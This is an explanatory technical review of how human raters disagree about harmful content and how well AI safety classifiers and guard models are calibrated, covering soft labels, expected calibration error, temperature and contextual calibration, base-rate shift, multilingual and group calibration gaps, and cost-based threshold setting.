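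In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of stable personal differences. They asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of one person's ratings, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. If disagreement were pure noise, a person's own ratings should not have improved the predictions. Some of the gain may reflect how people use the scale, since two people who think a prompt is equally harmful may rate it 60 and 80. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits.

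### Disagreement on borderline prompts

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) deliberately collected hard cases for AIMS, a newer dataset described in *Paved with True Intents*. They trained three classifiers on part of an existing safety dataset and selected prompts that the classifiers gave an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then labelled the prompts "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful", producing 1,724 usable annotations of 1,275 prompts. These labels combine a verdict with the rater's certainty, so they don't measure how severe the harm is.

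On the 225 prompts with more than one annotator, most disagreements were between adjacent levels. When Ferrao and colleagues reduced the four levels to "safe" and "harmful", Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

They interpret the pattern as showing that annotators seldom disagreed about whether something was safe or harmful. That seems too generous, because "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are adjacent levels but opposite verdicts. If the two classes were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two annotators gave opposite verdicts in roughly 22% of comparisons.

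The new labels also differed from the original dataset's for 27.5% of prompts. Training a classifier on the new labels instead of the old ones, with everything else unchanged, raised its average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. So moderate agreement on prompts chosen for their difficulty is no reason to discard the labels. But a kappa measured on such prompts is weak evidence of how often people disagree on ordinary ones.

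### Keeping the disagreement as a soft label

If 60% of raters would call an answer harmful, a guard model's prediction of 0.6 matches that share, while a prediction of 1 overstates their agreement. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better. If each rating counts as an outcome, 0.6 gets a lower score than 1.

- **Predicting 0.6:** 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24
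- **Predicting 1:** 0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0 − 1)² = 0.40

More generally, if a share *p* of raters say "harmful" and the model predicts *q*, the expected score is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the model's error, and the second is the raters' disagreement, which no model can remove. Predicting 0.6 is the best possible here because it makes the first term zero, leaving only the second term of 0.24.

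Using the majority label reverses this ranking. If the outcome is "harmful", a prediction of 1 scores a perfect 0 and a prediction of 0.6 scores 0.16. A developer who trains or tests on majority labels rewards the model for certainty that the raters don't have.

Soft labels are imprecise when there are few raters. If 60% of people would call an item harmful, the majority of a three-person panel will still call it safe about 35% of the time. The share from three raters can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and its standard error is about 0.28. With 104 raters, as in DICES-350, the standard error is about 0.05. Developers can still train on two or three ratings per item, because the errors partly cancel across thousands of similar items, but testing a claim about a single item takes many more ratings.

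The most direct test of soft labels would be to train the same guard model twice, once on majority verdicts and once on shares, and compare the two on new raters. Li and colleagues ran a weaker test. They compared an existing guard model's probabilities and verdicts with their human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| WildGuard's probability | 0.364 |
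| Random guess | 0.386 |
| WildGuard's verdict (0 or 1) | 0.403 |
| GPT-4.1's own rating | 0.263 |

WildGuard's probability was closer to people's ratings than its verdict was, and the verdict did worse than random guessing. The verdict did badly partly because the researchers chose mostly prompts of intermediate harm, for which a 0 or a 1 is often far off. The ratings also measure how harmful people find a prompt, while WildGuard's probability concerns whether it is harmful at all. The result supports keeping the probability, but it doesn't show that training on soft labels works. Ferrao and colleagues had labels that recorded uncertainty but reduced them to two classes for training.

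### When a rater would accept both answers

Even a large, careful survey can hide disagreement if each rater has to choose one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this "forced choice" with a "response set", where raters select every answer they consider reasonable. The paper calls a task indeterminate when more than one answer can be correct.

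Two answers can have the same soft label even when raters judge them differently. Suppose 60% of raters choose "harmful" for each answer in a forced choice, so both get a soft label of 0.6. For answer A, 60% think only "harmful" is reasonable and 40% think only "harmless" is. For answer B, 20% think only "harmful" is reasonable, and the other 80% would accept either label and split evenly when forced to choose. Everyone therefore accepts "harmful" for answer B, but only 60% do for answer A.

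Guerdan and colleagues prove that we cannot in general tell from forced choices which situation we are in, even if raters make no mistakes. One remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

This affects the choice of an automated judge because people and models may resolve the same uncertainty differently. When both could accept either label, a person might usually choose "harmless" and a model "harmful". Their forced choices would then disagree even though they interpret the text the same way.

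In a case study, Guerdan and colleagues compared five language models as judges of toxic online comments. The human data contained only forced choices, so they modelled the response sets, varying the assumed chance that a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then used each of several measures of agreement with people to select a judge, and checked how often its decisions to allow or remove comments matched the human ones. The table gives this rate in brackets.

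| Assumed chance | Picked by agreement with the majority | Picked by squared error on response sets | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.61) | Mistral Small (0.06) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.61) |
| 0.2 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.68) | Mistral Small (0.52) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.68) |
| 0.3 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.55) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.79) | Mistral Small (0.84) |
| 0.4 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.42) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.96) | Mistral Small (1.00) |

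At an assumed chance of 0.3, choosing a judge by its agreement with the majority gives one that performs 34% worse than the best judge. At an assumed chance of 0, choosing by squared error is far worse, giving a judge that matches the human decisions only 6% of the time. A measure that uses the full range of ratings can still lead to a bad choice if the judge will be used to make yes-or-no decisions.

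Mistral Small's rise from 0.06 to 1.00 also looks like the result of flagging almost everything. As the assumed chance increases, more comments count as toxic, until flagging everything is correct. The study shows that the best judge can depend on how raters would have filled in a form they never saw. Evaluators would have to give raters that form to find out which row of the table applies.

### Writing a more detailed rule

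If unclear rules cause much of the disagreement, developers can write better ones. Berlin and Swanda (2026) did this at Cisco with the help of AI, as they describe in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They wrote a long document for each category of harm, with required elements, exceptions and worked examples. The one on harassment has more than 300 lines. When language models from different companies disagree about a conversation, the AI traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and proposes a correction, which a person accepts or rejects.

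They then gave the same documents to people and to language models and asked whether the user in each of 392 HarmBench conversations intended harm. This is how often a panel of three was not unanimous, per 1,000 conversations:

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models. They found two systematic causes, both of which are rater errors under the labeling rules. People often assigned a conversation to only one category, such as "financial harm", when it also met the definition of non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming surface features, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the written test.

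The documents also made models agree more often on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, but in 0.4 when given the full document. This 57-fold reduction was the largest in the study.

The strongest models here disagreed on fewer than 3 conversations in 1,000 when they applied a detailed rule. This is good evidence for categories, because when agreement is that high, a plain verdict loses little information about most ordinary traffic. A verdict is also easier to explain to a user than a score of 0.7.

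But part of the improvement probably comes from a narrower definition. The harassment document, for example, excludes hostility towards an AI and fiction without a real target. In one comparison it left only 16 positive cases, and models can agree very often when the answer is nearly always "no".

Agreement also doesn't make the rule right. Someone who considers a violent fantasy about an AI companion harmful will still think so after reading that the rule excludes it. The document changes the question from "Is this harmful?" to "Does this break our rule?", and its writers have to defend the rule on grounds other than agreement.

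The strongest models still disagreed 191 times on the WildChat sample. Berlin and Swanda checked some of these cases by hand and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a different but actual provision of the document. For instance, a rule against slurs might conflict with an exception for education. A human reader could decide only by relying on a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user. A soft label would be more informative than a verdict in these cases, so a developer can use a detailed rule for most conversations and probabilities for the rest.

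### Leaving out ambiguous items

The simplest response is to drop the items that people cannot agree on. Every dataset needs some cleaning. Ferrao and colleagues removed 222 of their 1,946 annotations (11.4%), mostly because annotators had flagged the prompts. Annotators could flag a prompt that was nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous, or that they wanted to avoid labelling for any other reason.

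A strict filter would remove much more. If it kept only the comparisons in which two AIMS annotators both chose "completely safe" or both chose "completely harmful", it would keep just 39.5% of them and discard about 60%.

Filtering also changes what a test measures. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of clear items and 60% of ambiguous ones, with raters' majority votes as the standard. If a fifth of the items are ambiguous, its overall accuracy is about 90%. Dropping those items raises it to 98%. The higher figure is correct for the remaining items but will mislead anyone who uses the judge on unfiltered answers.

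Filtering out ambiguous requests can still be the right choice. Researchers comparing two attack methods may want only requests that judges rarely get wrong, such as those in ReliableBench, a set filtered to easily judged requests. They then need to publish the share of items they removed. Keeping the ambiguous items as a separate group and reporting results for both groups is better still, because it preserves coverage without treating the hard cases as if they had clear answers.

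### Objections to counting raters

The share of raters who call a text harmful measures their opinion, which can be wrong about the actual harm. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller and only 30% of lay raters notice. The soft label of 0.3 correctly predicts how lay raters will react, but it is far too low as an estimate of the danger. Prejudice can also lead a large majority to rate a harmless text as harmful, for example because it is about an unpopular religion.

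The objection is sound if someone reads the share as a degree of moral or physical harm. A defender of soft labels can reply that 0.3 only describes the judgments of lay raters. An evaluator who wants to know whether the dose is dangerous should ask pharmacists. Majority labels have the same weakness and are worse, because the same vote would have labeled the painkiller answer "safe" and hidden the 30% who objected.

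An average can also hide the views of the people a reply targets. In the lynching example, 70% of the 23 Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. In a population that is 13% Black, roughly the US share, about 40% would call it unsafe if everyone else answered as the White raters did. A majority vote would then label the reply safe, and a soft label of 0.4 would not show that most Black raters objected.

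Evaluators can publish the shares for each group next to the overall figure. Oesterling and colleagues go further and suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the rules learned from the majority. The system would then flag anything that either set marks as unsafe. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also blocks more harmless answers and gives no weight to a group that considers the majority too strict.

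Estimates from small groups of raters are also imprecise. The gap of 34 percentage points between Black and White raters has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 60 points, and it may be unusually large because Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration. Chance can also make similar groups appear to disagree. If 40% of each of five populations would call an answer harmful, and 20 raters are sampled from each, at least one group will show a majority for "harmful" about half the time.

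A multilevel model can reduce such false alarms if it gives each group its own adjustment for each conversation. Homan and colleagues describe this option but leave it out of their main models. Such a model would pull a surprising result from 20 people towards the average, but it would do the same to a small group's real objection. Telling the two apart takes more raters from that group.

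## How well calibrated are safety classifiers, and can they be corrected?

Checking a classifier's scores against a set of human-labelled items takes little more than sorting and counting. Researchers have done this for more than a dozen guard models, and for most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was over ten percentage points. Simple corrections can remove much of that error, but they work well only on content that resembles the sample used to fit them.

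### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram plots a classifier's confidence in the label it chose against how often that label was right. The researcher sorts the verdicts into bins of similar confidence and draws one point or bar per bin. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show that the classifier is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of verdicts in it. Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts and three bins:

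| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 |

ECE = (20 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.14) / 100 = 0.11

Small samples inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has only four verdicts in a bin, all at 0.75 confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 0.75 by 16 points on average, just by chance. ECE also depends on the number of bins, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

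ECE can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a guard model gives half of all items a harm score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. Its confidence in every verdict is then 0.8. If 70% of its "unsafe" verdicts and 90% of its "safe" verdicts are right, its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero. But both harm scores are too high by 0.1, because 70% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful and 10% of those scored 0.2 are.

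Even perfect calibration doesn't make a classifier useful. Take 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and two classifiers:

- **Classifier A** gives every prompt a score of 0.10.
- **Classifier B** gives 100 prompts a score of 0.91, and 91 of them are harmful. It gives the other 900 a score of 0.01, and 9 of them are harmful.

Classifiers A and B both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but A gives every prompt the base rate as its score, so its scores can't be used to decide which prompts to block. The Brier score, for which lower is better, distinguishes the two classifiers, at 0.09 for A and about 0.017 for B. If a report gives only ECE, readers can't tell which kind of classifier it describes.

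### What the audits found

In the first broad audit, released in 2024 and presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on answers (MD-Judge). The Llama Guard models and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. When the Llama Guard models were wrong, they had usually labelled harmful text "safe". The original Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest and flagged only 2% of the harmless ones.

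The prompt average is easy to misread because two of its seven datasets (SimpleSafetyTests and a set of plain HarmBench requests) contain only harmful items. A program that labeled every input unsafe with 100% certainty would have a perfect ECE of 0% on both. A guard model that gave every item a 0.8 probability of being unsafe would have an ECE of 20%, even if exactly 80% of similar prompts in ordinary traffic were harmful. On a harmful-only dataset, ECE therefore mostly measures a model's tendency to label inputs unsafe.

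Leaving those two datasets out changes the ranking. WildGuard's average rises from 14.4% to 18.1%, while the average for Aegis-Guard-Permissive, a guard model from Nvidia, falls from 22.0% to 15.5%, which puts it in first place.

Liu and colleagues also tested prompts containing jailbreaks. WildGuard had the best F1 of the group on these, 92.8%, but an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues rightly warn that good verdicts can come with unreliable confidence, but overconfidence alone can't explain an ECE this high. An F1 of 92.8% allows at most 13.4% wrong verdicts, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures are right, at least 21 points of the ECE come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

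Hu's Safety-Flag, from July 2026, avoids one-sided test sets. It puts seven safety benchmarks into a single format, with about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful. Six general-purpose models and four guard models judged the same items. The general-purpose models were on average 94% confident and 74% accurate, but they are small open models, so these results are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

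Among the five models that Hu ranked, ECE over all items ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo had the lowest ECE but missed 54% of the harmful items. It was better calibrated than the others partly because its predictions were less confident. Calibration also differed widely between benchmarks. OLMo's ECE was 0.039 on one of them and 0.446 on BeaverTails, a set of prompt-answer pairs on which it missed 94% of the harmful items.

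Hu also measured calibration within each class, by computing ECE separately for harmful and harmless items:

| Model | ECE on harmful items | ECE on harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.030 | 0.730 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.310 | 0.063 |

Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, a bias the table makes obvious. Calibration within a class is useful for finding such errors, but it is a poor test of whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated overall, so developers shouldn't try to reduce both columns to zero. If 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful, the score is exactly right, yet the harmful items show a gap of 0.2 and the harmless ones a gap of 0.8. Both columns would be zero only if the classifier scored every harmful item 1 and every harmless item 0.

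The guard models did better than the general ones on false alarms and ECE, but two of them missed far more. These averages leave out one benchmark about everyday morality, which guard models aren't built to judge:

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
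| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |

Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage because their training data overlapped with one benchmark each. Excluding those overlaps, the four guard models' expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.13. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items counted as its misses are ones it was never meant to flag.

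For all six general models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. OLMo's ECE, for example, was 0.127 with token probabilities and 0.040 with stated confidence. However, token probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Newer guard models

*Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) covers more recent guard models on seven datasets. Besides ECE and the Brier score, it reports log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Log loss penalizes confident errors severely. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives one in a million, the loss is 13.8.

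| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4's ECE was unremarkable, but its log loss was worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time, so it must have assigned almost complete certainty to some wrong answers. Qwen3Guard was the best of all 13 models at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its ECE was among the higher ones.

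LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, hides parts of the text and measures how well it can restore them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It then chooses the label that gave the better restoration, rather than predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe". This may be why its scores are better calibrated, but the paper directly compares the two methods only on classification, not calibration, so the training could also be the cause.

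One of the seven datasets contains only harmless prompts, which favours guard models that rarely flag anything. Without that dataset, LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest ECE of the five models, at 0.077, and WildGuard replaces Llama Guard 3 in second place.

Some of the miscalibration comes from guard models judging the prompt when they are asked to judge the answer. *Safety Reconstructed* paired the same safe answer with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and asked for a verdict on the answer. The unsafe prompt raised Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points and LLaDA-Guard's by 6. Liu and colleagues had found a similar problem in Llama Guard 3, which gave a blank answer a 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. A refusal is usually a safe answer to an unsafe prompt, so this error is likely to be common when guard models act as judges.

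All these figures concern labels for a finished text, and calibration can look quite different when scores are used to predict another event. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked how likely a model was to end up with an unsafe answer after writing only its first few tokens. They let the model finish each beginning 16 times and had a judge label the results. In one of their tests, a version of Qwen3Guard built for unfinished answers had an ECE of 0.098, compared with 0.025 for a model they had trained to predict this outcome.

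### Correcting the scores

The common corrections adjust the guard model's output without changing the model itself. They are easiest to compare using the log-odds *z*, which is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". A *z* of 0 corresponds to a harm score of 0.5, and a positive *z* means the model gives "unsafe" a higher probability than "safe".

| Method | What it does | What it needs | Can it change a verdict at 0.5? |
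|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divides *z* by one number | A labelled sample | No |
| Platt scaling | Multiplies *z* by one number and adds another | A labelled sample | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | Replaces scores with a rising staircase | A larger labelled sample | Yes |
| Contextual calibration | Subtracts the *z* of a blank input | No labels, but access to the instructions | Yes |

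**Temperature scaling** computes a new score from *z* and a temperature *T*:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logit, *z*, by a positive number called the temperature. If *z* is 4, a temperature of 2 lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.88. To choose the temperature, a developer tries different values on labelled items that the model hasn't trained on and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of *z* or the order of the items, so every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. A team that uses only those verdicts gains nothing from temperature scaling. At a threshold of 0.9, though, the item in the example would no longer count as harmful.

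In Hu's experiment, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.68, which gives an idea of how inflated the original numbers were. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half:

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
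| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Llama-3.1-8B still flags 85% of harmless items after this correction. It just does so with less confidence.

Liu and colleagues got much smaller improvements from the same method. They fitted each temperature on 450 labelled items from XSTest and used it on the other datasets. Average ECE on prompts fell by 2.2 points at best. On answers it fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guard models and rose for MD-Judge, from 11.4% to 14.5%. The main difference is probably the fitting data, since Hu's two halves came from the same pool. Liu and colleagues tested this by fitting on 100 labelled items from the WildGuard team's training data instead. On WildGuardTest prompts, Llama Guard 3's ECE was 20.5% without correction, 20.4% with the XSTest temperature and 16.4% with the WildGuard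 temperature. On answers, the XSTest temperature raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the WildGuard temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

**Platt scaling** adds a second adjustable number:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

The number *a* works like a temperature, and *b* shifts every score up or down. The shift suits a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, which tends towards "unsafe" regardless of the input. It also changes verdicts, so the developer has to check false alarms and misses again.

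**Isotonic regression** requires only that a higher original score never leads to a lower corrected one, and assumes no formula for the correction. Suppose a developer sorts the labelled items by score into four equal groups, and the harmful shares are 10%, 30%, 20% and 70%. The middle two are out of order, so the method merges them, and the corrected scores are 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.70. This can repair errors of almost any shape. But each corrected score depends only on the items in its group, so a small sample produces scores that reflect chance. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hu tried isotonic regression or Platt scaling, though both are standard methods.

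**Contextual calibration** estimates a model's built-in bias toward "safe" or "unsafe" by giving it an input with no content, such as a single space. Llama Guard 3 gives a space a 9.5% chance of being unsafe. The method then rescales the model's scores so that 0.095 becomes 0.5, which raises a score of 0.30 to 0.80.

Liu and colleagues recommend this correction for prompts because it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guard models they tested on them. Much of that success comes from the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts. On the five mixed datasets, the correction lowered the average ECE of only two models, the original Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive.

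Contextual calibration corrects a classifier's scores using its score for an input with no content, such as a space, but it can make calibration worse. WildGuard gives a space only a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, so after the correction it flags anything it originally scored above 0.5%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on two harmful-only datasets, where flagging everything is correct. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. When the guard models classified answers instead of prompts, contextual calibration made seven of the nine worse, and MD-Judge's ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

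A related method, batch calibration, estimates a model's bias toward one label from its average score over a batch of unlabelled items. If most of the batch is harmful, the method treats the high average as bias and wrongly lowers the scores. On the harmful-only sets, it raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.4% to 25.2% and from 6.3% to 30.6%.

### When harm is rarer than in the test

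A correction that is perfect on a test set can still fail in use if the share of harmful items is different there. About half of Hu's items are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* also assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common when it converts LLaDA-Guard's comparison into a probability.

Suppose a guard model is calibrated on a balanced test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Fifty of them score about 0.8, and 40 of those are harmful. The developer then uses the model on 100,000 real prompts, of which 1% are harmful. If each kind of prompt gets the same scores as before, this is what happens at 0.8:

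| | Test set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts in total | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Harmful prompts scored about 0.8 | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless prompts scored about 0.8 | 10 | 990 |
| Harmful share at this score | 80% | 3.9% |

So a score of 0.8 now means a 4% chance of harm. The general rule uses odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

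odds in traffic = odds on the test set × (base-rate odds in traffic / base-rate odds on the test set)

Here that gives 4 × (1/99) / 1, or about 0.04. A prompt in this traffic would need a score of 0.99 on the balanced scale to have even a 50% chance of being harmful. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts about 4.6 from every *z*. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

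The rule needs an estimate of the base rate, and it assumes that both harmful and harmless prompts in traffic resemble those in the test. The assumption about harmless prompts is often wrong, because test designers like to include harmless prompts that look dangerous, while most real users ask about ordinary things such as recipes and spreadsheets. If harmless prompts in traffic were only a tenth as likely to score 0.8, there would be 99 of them at that score instead of 990, and the chance of harm would be 29%. The rule is useful for a first estimate, but the developer still has to label a sample of real traffic to find out whether the answer is closer to 4% or 29%.

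### New attacks, new models and new instructions

Safety classifiers can be much less well calibrated when attackers alter the content. Liu and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.8% for Llama Guard 3 on plain HarmBench requests and 46.2% on a HarmBench set with jailbreaks. Temperature scaling fitted on XSTest reduced the error on the jailbreak set only to 44.5%. Luo and colleagues' correction also left a much larger error on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones.

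A classifier may have a low overall expected calibration error (ECE) and still be badly calibrated on attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested detectors for hidden instructions in documents. One had an ECE of 0.062 over all items and 0.907 on the attacks alone. Biswas proves that this can happen whenever attacks are rare, because each missed attack adds at most 1/*N* to the ECE of a set with *N* items. For example, ten completely confident misses among 10,000 items add no more than 0.001.

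Like any ECE computed only on harmful items, the figure for attacks alone can be high even when a detector is well calibrated overall. About 7% of the items in this test were attacks, so a detector that gave every item a score of 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an ECE of 0.93 on the attacks. The ECE of 0.907 therefore shows that the detector failed to recognize these attacks, which is a serious security problem but not one a developer can fix by rescaling its scores.

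A judge's calibration can also change with the model whose answers it grades. Liu and colleagues grouped answers to jailbreak prompts by the model that wrote them, and Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr, two open models. Each group contained only 33 to 69 answers spread over 15 bins, so chance explains some of the difference. In a separate test on GPT-4's answers, all nine guard models had an ECE of 0.0%, because GPT-4 refused so clearly that its answers were easy to classify. Evaluators who check a judge on one model's answers therefore learn little about its calibration on another's, especially if the new model refuses less often.

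Changing the judge's instructions can undo a correction. When Hu swapped which letter meant "flag" and which meant "do not flag", OLMo's false alarms on the morality benchmark rose from 3% to 73%, and its misses fell from 80% to 2%. A temperature fitted before the swap would be useless afterwards. Rewording the policy had less effect, and changed the direction of the errors in only one of 12 tests.

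### Calibrated overall but not for everyone

A score can be calibrated for all users together and still be wrong for some of them, such as those who don't write in English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models that give a probability for each possible answer, using the same questions in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8.

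On safety questions, accuracy fell by 4.3 points but confidence by only 1.3. Swahili was the worst case, with accuracy falling by about 15 points and overconfidence growing by 11.6. A guard model checked only in English could look reliable even if its scores in Swahili were far too confident.

Tamil appeared much safer, with a drop of 5 points, but this may be due to the translation method. People had translated the Swahili toxicity items, while a language model had translated the Tamil ones. In all 23 comparisons on two other benchmarks, models scored higher on a language model's translation than on a human translation of the same questions. Developers who machine-translate their English safety tests may therefore underestimate the problem.

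Du and colleagues then fitted a separate temperature for each language on 500 labelled items, which cut average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Using the English temperature for every language overcorrected, leaving the models underconfident by 2.1 points. Outside English, the models' confidence scores were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which temperature scaling cannot fix.

Calibration can also differ by the group a text mentions. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a classifier to find toxic comments on news sites. Its ECE was 0.013 overall, but for comments that mention particular groups, it ranged from 0.039 for women to 0.144 for Jewish people.

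The overall calibration error is so low because 91% of the test comments mention none of the listed groups, and the classifier was well calibrated on those. For the same reason, temperature scaling produced a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. A higher temperature might have improved calibration on comments about minorities, but it would have worsened it on all the others.

Some groups were small (only 83 comments mentioned Jewish people), so chance inflates their expected calibration error (ECE). But chance is unlikely to explain all of the differences between groups, because the classifier was also wrong about four times as often on comments mentioning white people as on comments mentioning no group.

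Surana tried two ways of fixing this during training. Giving rare groups more weight improved the ranking of comments but made calibration worse. The gap in ECE between comments mentioning white people and comments mentioning no group grew from 0.077 to 0.232. The other method focused training on whichever group the classifier handled worst. It removed the clear differences in calibration, but mainly by making calibration worse for comments mentioning no group, whose ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

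A stricter goal is multicalibration, which requires the scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list:

P(harmful | score = s, group = g) = s, for every score *s* and every listed group *g*

A separate temperature for each language works because a prompt is usually in one language. But a comment can mention both Muslims and women, and the temperatures for the two groups might give it different scores. Multicalibration methods aim to give each comment a single corrected score that is calibrated for both groups. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses sets of decision trees to find such scores. Its tests include about 448,000 online comments and eight groups defined by the identities the comments mention.

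The method protects only the groups on the list, and it needs enough labelled examples of each, which is hardest for small groups. If 83 comments mention a group and a developer divides them into ten score ranges, each range has about eight comments, too few to tell a true harm rate of 60% from one of 80%.

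## Where should the threshold be set?

A chatbot must either show an answer or withhold it, so even a well-calibrated harmfulness score has to be turned into a yes-or-no decision. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, describe many commercial filters as a risk score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones, so the right setting depends on how bad each mistake is.

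### The cost of each mistake

Suppose an answer has a harm probability of *p*. Blocking it is a mistake if it is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Showing it is a mistake if it is harmful, which has a probability of *p*. The expected costs are:

- **Block:** (1 − p) × C_false alarm
- **Show:** p × C_miss

Blocking costs no more than showing when p × C_miss ≥ (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

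p ≥ C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If showing a harmful answer (a miss) is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one (a false alarm), the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. A developer who leaves it at 0.5 is treating the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

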